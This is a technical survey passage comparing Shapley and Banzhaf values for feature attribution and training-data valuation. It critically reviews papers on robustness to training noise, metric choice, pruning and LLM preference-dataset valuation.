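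They also tried a value function that takes less computation, the probability that the prediction stays the same when the absent features are random. They tested it on all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees. The standard SHAP program gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 43 inputs, while the modified program did so for none. But this version has no guarantee, and known examples suggest it can fail on other yes-or-no classifiers.

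Sufficiency is also a coarse measure, because it treats all insufficient sets alike. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a case with three features in which any two are sufficient, so all three get the same repaired score. But of the alternative inputs that change the prediction, one differs from the original only in features 1 and 2, four differ only in 1 and 3, and two differ only in 2 and 3. The paper lets v(S) measure how many of these inputs we rule out by fixing the features in S. Up to a constant factor, the Banzhaf values are then 2.5, 1.5 and 3, so feature 3 is the most important. These scores can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees.

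The 2026 paper compares repaired Shapley rankings with the SHAP program's rankings on 11 datasets, scoring the overlap between their top five features from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for iris flowers to 0.00 for handwritten digits. The paper's conclusion of "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the flowers, and low overlap does not show which ranking is better. Sufficiency was also checked only against a sample of inputs. When images have hundreds of pixels, a set of pixels can pass simply because no other image in the sample has the same values for those pixels.

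### Features that help only when little else is visible

A feature can also have a positive attribution score even though it hurts the prediction being explained. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) call an image region a *contextual distractor* if adding it to the rest of the image lowers the score of the class being explained. They trained networks to recognise cats, dogs and birds after adding a red marker to every dog image, 30% of cat images and no bird images. In the cat images they selected, the marker raised the cat score when the visible patches gave little evidence of a cat, and lowered it when they gave strong evidence.

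They compare semivalues with the *least core*, a way of dividing v(all players) that minimizes ε, the largest amount by which any coalition's share falls short of its own value. The rest of the image must receive at least its own value minus ε, so the distractor receives at most its leave-one-out score plus ε. A semivalue that gives the distractor more than this exceeds every score the least core allows it. This applies to both Shapley and weighted Banzhaf values, but the bound is too loose to be useful if ε is large.

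Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that if a distractor's average contribution never rises as more of the image becomes visible, giving more weight to large coalitions never increases the semivalue's excess over the least core. In weighted Banzhaf values, raising p, the probability that each other patch is present, gives large coalitions more weight.

Switching from Shapley to the ordinary Banzhaf value may change little. Suppose the distractor's average contribution falls linearly from 1 when nothing else is visible to −1 in the complete image. The Shapley and ordinary Banzhaf values are then both 0, while the weighted Banzhaf value is 1 − 2p. The decline in the experiments was nearly linear, and the results fit this pattern. The table shows the average excess over the least core when the marker counts as one player, for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16).

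| Network | p = 0.2 | Banzhaf (p = 0.5) | p = 0.8 | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.457 | 0.091 | −0.145 | 0.138 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.742 | 0.610 | −0.093 | 0.703 |

The researchers chose images in which the marker's effect changed sign, so these figures do not show how common the problem is. They also do not show that the least core is right, since it is just another rule for dividing credit. Leave-one-out directly tests whether a region hurts the model's output on the complete image, and it takes two runs.

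### Average effects are not reasons

Defenders of these scores reply that the critics are asking a different question. Naudot and colleagues argue that a power index explains only the kinds of changes it is designed to detect, so the game has to match the question. In the two-feature model, a score of 0 for feature 1 is correct as an average effect, because learning its value raises the expected output in one case and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The critics accept much of this, and their 2025 paper attributes the problem to the value function, not the Shapley value itself.

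Relevance also has weaknesses. A sufficient set must guarantee the prediction for every possible input, including combinations that never occur in practice. Relevance ignores how often a feature matters. Suppose a rule returns yes if feature A is 1, or if 30 other features are all 1. When all 31 are 1, each is relevant. With a baseline of zeros, A has a Banzhaf value of almost 1, while each of the others has a value of about one in a billion. The Banzhaf values are far more informative for someone who wants to know which features usually change the output.

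But the defence fails when someone presents the scores as reasons for a decision. A rejected loan applicant who is told that income scored zero will conclude that income played no part, even though it may have been enough to guarantee the rejection.

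## Do Banzhaf values rank training data more reliably?

Banzhaf values usually give more repeatable rankings than Shapley values when training is random. But the difference is smaller than the best-known comparison suggests, and a repeatable ranking is not always useful.

Wang and Jia pointed out that randomness in training can affect an example's measured marginal contribution much more than the example itself does. A neural network normally starts from random weights and sees its training examples in a random order, so two networks trained on the same data can differ in accuracy. One example among thousands changes accuracy very little.

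To measure this, they took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and mislabelled 10% of them. They trained five networks on each sampled coalition, each with a different random seed, which gave five versions of every score. They compared the five resulting rankings of 20 images using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Average rank correlation between runs |
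|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | 0.856 |

### Was the comparison fair?

All three scores had a budget of 50,000 coalitions, but only the Banzhaf scores used sample reuse, which applies all 50,000 results to every image. The Shapley estimator adds images one at a time in a random order. One order of 2,000 images takes 2,000 coalitions, so the budget covers 25 orders, and each image's score is an average of only 25 differences.

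Training noise with standard deviation σ adds an error of about 0.28σ to each Shapley estimate and 0.009σ to each Banzhaf estimate, a thirtyfold difference due to the choice of estimator. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend on the estimators, and used the best one they knew for each score. Newer Shapley estimators that reuse every evaluation would probably narrow the gap.

The five runs also used the same coalitions, so they shared the same sampling error. Even if every image had the same true Banzhaf value, some would happen to fall in coalitions that train well and would get higher estimates in all five runs. In that case, if the variance in accuracy between coalitions were six times the variance between seeds, the correlation between runs would be about 6/7, or 0.86, although the ranking would be meaningless. The reported 0.856 shows that training noise barely affects the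 estimates, but not that they are close to the true values. Drawing new coalitions for each run would have tested both.

In a second experiment, Wang and Jia trained repeatedly on each coalition, averaged the results, and compared the rankings from these averages with one based on 50 repeats. Banzhaf rankings were again the most stable on both datasets. But the budget was 2,000 coalitions, enough for only four orderings of the 500 CIFAR-10 images, so the estimator again put Shapley values at a disadvantage.

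### The safety margin

Wang and Jia also give a theoretical argument that does not depend on any estimator. Two examples i and j are *separated* by t if, at every coalition size, v(S with i) − v(S with j) averages at least t over the coalitions S that contain neither example. We measure a disturbance of v by the square root of the sum of its squared errors over all 2^n coalitions. The *safety margin* of a score is the size of the smallest disturbance that can tie or reverse the score's ranking of some pair separated by t.

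They prove that no semivalue has a larger safety margin than the Banzhaf value, whose margin is t × 2^(n/2−1). The margin of leave-one-out is only t, and the Shapley value lies in between. The Banzhaf margin is so large because the difference between two Banzhaf values is a plain average of v(S with i) − v(S with j) over all S. Other semivalues give some coalitions more weight, so a disturbance concentrated on those coalitions does more damage. A few semivalues match the Banzhaf margin by weighting odd and even coalition sizes differently, but there is no natural reason to do that.

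The published margins are too large by a factor of √2. With two examples a and b, where v({a}) exceeds v({b}) by t, the formula gives a Banzhaf margin of t. But lowering v({a}) by t/2 and raising v({b}) by t/2 produces a tie, and the size of that disturbance is t/√2. The error arises because the proof's sum of squared weights omits half of the affected coalitions. The same correction applies to every semivalue, so the Banzhaf value still has the largest margin.

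For 20 examples, the margins are as follows.

| Score | Published margin | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | t | 0.7t |
| Shapley | 13t | 9.2t |
| Banzhaf | 512t | 362t |

The Banzhaf margin and the disturbance it is compared with both grow exponentially with n. If v is wrong by e in every coalition, the total disturbance is e × 2^(n/2). The published margin therefore corresponds to an error of t/2 per coalition, regardless of the number of examples.

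Every other semivalue, even leave-one-out, also preserves the order of i and j when the error in each coalition's value is smaller than t/2. Such errors change v(S with i) − v(S with j) by less than t, so its average at every coalition size stays positive. The Banzhaf value's exponential advantage appears only if we limit the total error and let an adversary decide where it goes. Leave-one-out compares i and j using just two coalitions, so the adversary can put all the error there.

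Wang and Jia defend this worst-case approach by arguing that training noise is hard to describe mathematically and that software bugs or deliberate attacks could also make v wrong. They also list it as a limitation, since ordinary training noise is not adversarial.

A better argument for the Banzhaf value is that it averages out ordinary noise. Suppose we train once on every coalition drawn from 20 examples, and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ. The error in the difference between two examples' scores is then about 0.003σ for Banzhaf, 0.11σ for Shapley and 1.4σ for leave-one-out. But this calculation assumes we can train on every coalition, and the Banzhaf value is guaranteed to be best only if separation and noise are the same at every coalition size.

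### When other weights are steadier

Li and Yu reported in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023) that the Banzhaf value is not always the most robust choice in practice. Weighted Banzhaf values, which include each of the other examples with some probability p instead of one half, sometimes gave more consistent rankings.

If the noise varies with coalition size and errors are independent, the most reliable way to compare two examples is to weight each coalition in proportion to the separation at its size divided by the noise variance at that size. Equal weights are best only if this ratio is constant. Suppose the separation is constant but each added example cuts the noise variance by a third. The best weights then grow by half with each added example, which gives the weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.6.

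Noise that falls as the training set grows therefore favours a p above one half. But individual examples may matter less in a large training set, which favours a lower p. The best p depends on the dataset and the training method.

### Results on thirteen datasets

Wang and Jia tested two uses of the scores on 13 datasets, with neural networks as the models. In the first, they rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and used them to weight the examples in a new training run. In the second, they gave 10% of the examples wrong labels and flagged the 10% with the lowest scores. Because the two percentages are equal, the F1 score is the share of wrong labels found, and random flagging would score about 0.10.

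| Dataset | Accuracy after reweighting, Banzhaf | Accuracy after reweighting, Shapley | Wrong labels found (F1), Banzhaf | Wrong labels found (F1), Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Click | 0.600 | 0.589 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Fraud | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Credit card | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
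| Vehicle | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Apsfail | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Phoneme | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Wind | 0.832 | 0.825 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Pol | 0.856 | 0.836 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| CPU | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

When used to reweight training examples, Banzhaf values matched or beat Shapley values on every dataset, and another semivalue did better only on Apsfail and CPU. The gains were small, with a median of 0.7 percentage points over Shapley values and 1.7 points over weighting every example equally.

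Using Banzhaf values identified more wrong labels than using Shapley values on eight datasets and fewer on four, but most of the four losses were much larger than the eight gains. The average F1 score was 0.33 for Banzhaf and 0.35 for Shapley, so the paper's claim that Banzhaf performs best overall is not well supported.

Banzhaf values did better on all four of the largest datasets. On the nine datasets with 200 examples, Banzhaf and Shapley values each won four and tied on one. The budget of 100,000 coalitions covers 500 orders of 200 examples but only 50 orders of the 2,000 images in each image dataset, so some of the Banzhaf advantage on large datasets probably comes from its estimator's reuse of samples.

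### Changing the metric changes the ranking

The choice of the metric that defines v is another source of instability besides random seeds, because several metrics are often reasonable.

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, varied one choice at a time and recorded the gap between each example's best and worst rank. The first choice was how to treat coalitions too small to train a sensible model. An analyst might give all coalitions below some size the same value as the empty set. Moving this threshold between zero and 10% of the data changed Shapley rankings considerably but barely changed Banzhaf rankings, because Banzhaf values give small coalitions almost no weight.

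Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings under the other two changes. One replaced a regression model's mean squared error with its square root, and the other varied the relative penalty for a classifier's false alarms. Mean squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, but not on how much better. Cutting the squared error from 9 to 4 is a gain of 5 and cutting it from 1 to 0 is a gain of 1, but after taking square roots, both gains are 1. A training example that mainly helps poor models therefore looks more valuable under mean squared error.

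Leave-one-out rankings do not change when we take the square root of v, because every score subtracts a value from the same v(all players). This is an advantage of leave-one-out, although its rankings are very sensitive to training noise.

Instability of this kind matters when people are paid for their data. Diehl and Wilson show that a dishonest valuer could try many defensible metrics and pick the one that most favours a chosen group of contributors. This takes little extra computation compared with estimating the scores. Banzhaf values can also be manipulated this way.

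*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares rankings under different metrics on eight datasets, each reduced to 100 training examples. It applies the Shapley and Banzhaf weights to the same training runs, which avoids the estimator problem in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The rank correlation it uses is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Log-loss, one of the metrics, scores predicted probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

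| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
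| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Banzhaf rankings were more consistent between accuracy and F1 on seven of the eight datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. They were more consistent between accuracy and log-loss on only three, and the correlation between the two Banzhaf rankings never exceeded 0.38. Switching from accuracy to log-loss is therefore likely to change the Banzhaf ranking substantially.

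Tamine and colleagues explain the first result geometrically. They plot each example as a point whose coordinates are its scores for two quantities, the share of test cases that the model correctly labels positive and the share that it labels positive, correctly or not. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these quantities plus a constant, and F1 can be approximated by a sum of the same form. Choosing a metric therefore means choosing a direction in the plot along which to rank the points. Under Banzhaf weights, the points lay almost on a straight line, so a moderate change of direction reversed the order of few pairs. This explanation does not cover log-loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities.

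The experimental set-up probably also helped the Banzhaf values. If every model labelled the same share of test cases positive, accuracy and F1 would rank examples identically under any semivalue. The experiments tied this share to the share of positive labels in the training data, which varies much more among tiny coalitions than among those with about half the data, which contribute most to the Banzhaf value.

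They also propose a robustness score, which measures how far the direction must turn on average before a given number of pairs swap. With 500 swaps out of 4,950 pairs, Banzhaf values scored higher than Shapley values on all eight datasets. But the average covers every possible direction, including metrics that reward mistakes, so it can be a poor guide to the metrics people use. On the Pol dataset, Banzhaf values had a better robustness score (0.19 against 0.09) but a worse correlation between accuracy and F1.

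### Redundant examples look worthless

A stable ranking can also lead to bad decisions when a dataset contains many similar examples. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, study *pruning*, or discarding the least valuable examples to save computation. They treat a dataset as separate clusters of interchangeable examples, and assume that a model gets a cluster's test cases right if it was trained on at least one example from that cluster.

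A cluster of m examples is another case where any one of m players is enough. If the cluster adds 1 to v, each member has a Banzhaf value of 2^(1−m) and a Shapley value of 1/m.

| Cluster size | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Banzhaf if the cluster contributes m instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

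Pruning the examples with the lowest Shapley or Banzhaf values can remove a whole large cluster, even though only some of its members are redundant. Suppose we have clusters of 3, 2, 2 and 1 examples, and each cluster contributes 1 as long as any member remains. Pruning by either value removes all three members of the largest cluster first, and the third removal loses that cluster's test cases. We could instead remove four examples without losing any test cases by keeping one from each cluster. Recalculating the values after each removal would achieve this, because the last member of a cluster has a value of 1, but it would require many more training runs.

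Banzhaf values do worse if larger clusters also account for more test cases, as they normally would. If a cluster's contribution is proportional to its size, every example has the same Shapley value, so ranking by Shapley value doesn't favor removing any cluster first. Banzhaf values still rank members of the largest clusters lowest, even though losing one of those clusters would do the most damage.

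The experiments suggest that this matters in practice. On CIFAR-10, pruning by Banzhaf value beat random pruning until about half of the data was gone. After that, pruning with estimates from 10,000 trained models did much worse than random pruning, while pruning with cruder estimates from 1,000 models stayed slightly better. Estimating the wrong quantity more accurately can make the result worse, and noise in the cruder estimates probably kept some members of large clusters in the training set by chance. With 5% of the data left, Banzhaf pruning gave an accuracy of 0.66 on the nomao dataset, compared with 0.79 for random pruning, and 0.56 on the pol dataset, compared with 0.67.

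Brajovic and colleagues replace the single score per training example with a score for each pair of training and test examples. They then choose a set of training examples that covers all the test cases, capping the credit any one test case can contribute. With some tuning, this gave the best accuracy in 28 of 36 comparisons. The pairwise scores are still estimates of weighted Banzhaf values, computed by sample reuse with each training example included with probability 0.03. This suggests that the main problem is adding up the scores over test cases and ranking examples one at a time.

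### Each coalition costs a training run

For large networks, the main obstacle is the computation needed to evaluate v. Wang and Jia used 100,000 coalitions to score at most 2,000 examples with small networks. If each training run took an hour, 100,000 runs would take one processor more than 11 years.

Larger datasets also need more precise estimates. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. After 5,000 runs, a sample-reuse estimate has a standard error of about 0.00014. Getting one more test image right raises accuracy by only 0.0001, so the estimate is too noisy to reliably detect a training example that helps with just one test image.

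Well-funded groups can train on this scale. Brajovic and colleagues cite researchers who trained thousands of networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The resulting table, with a score for each pair of training and test images, takes up about 250 gigabytes. Exact nearest-neighbour values, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, require no training runs, but they measure how useful an example is to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may differ from how useful it is to a neural network.

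Some recent methods replace most of the training runs with predictions. *DUPRE* (2025) predicts v for a coalition from how similar its data are to those of other coalitions. In a test with eight data owners as the players, predicted and actual Banzhaf values had a correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on a housing dataset, but the rank correlation on CIFAR-10 was only 0.70. Eight owners form only 256 coalitions, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work with thousands of separate examples.

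Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, avoid most of the retraining in one important special case. Developers often adjust a language model using datasets of preferred and rejected answers, and may want to know how much each dataset contributed. For a common family of training methods, each dataset changes the log-probabilities of the possible answers by an amount that does not depend on the other datasets, apart from a constant for each prompt. The model for any coalition can therefore be reconstructed as follows:

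1. Train one model on each dataset separately, starting from the same base model.
2. For a given answer, record how much each of these models changes the base model's log-probability.
3. Add the changes for the datasets in the coalition to the base model's log-probability.

Ten datasets then need 10 training runs instead of 1,023. The paper computes only Shapley values, but its reconstruction gives v for every coalition, so we can get Banzhaf values from the same models by weighting the coalitions differently. The two sets of values would be identical if v were the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers, because each dataset would add the same amount to every coalition. They can differ if v is a less direct measure, such as how often the model ranks the preferred answer first.

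The reconstruction is exact only if every training run reaches its theoretical optimum, which doesn't happen in real training. It also works only for values of v that depend on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Each player here is a whole dataset, and treating each example as a player would again require one training run per example.
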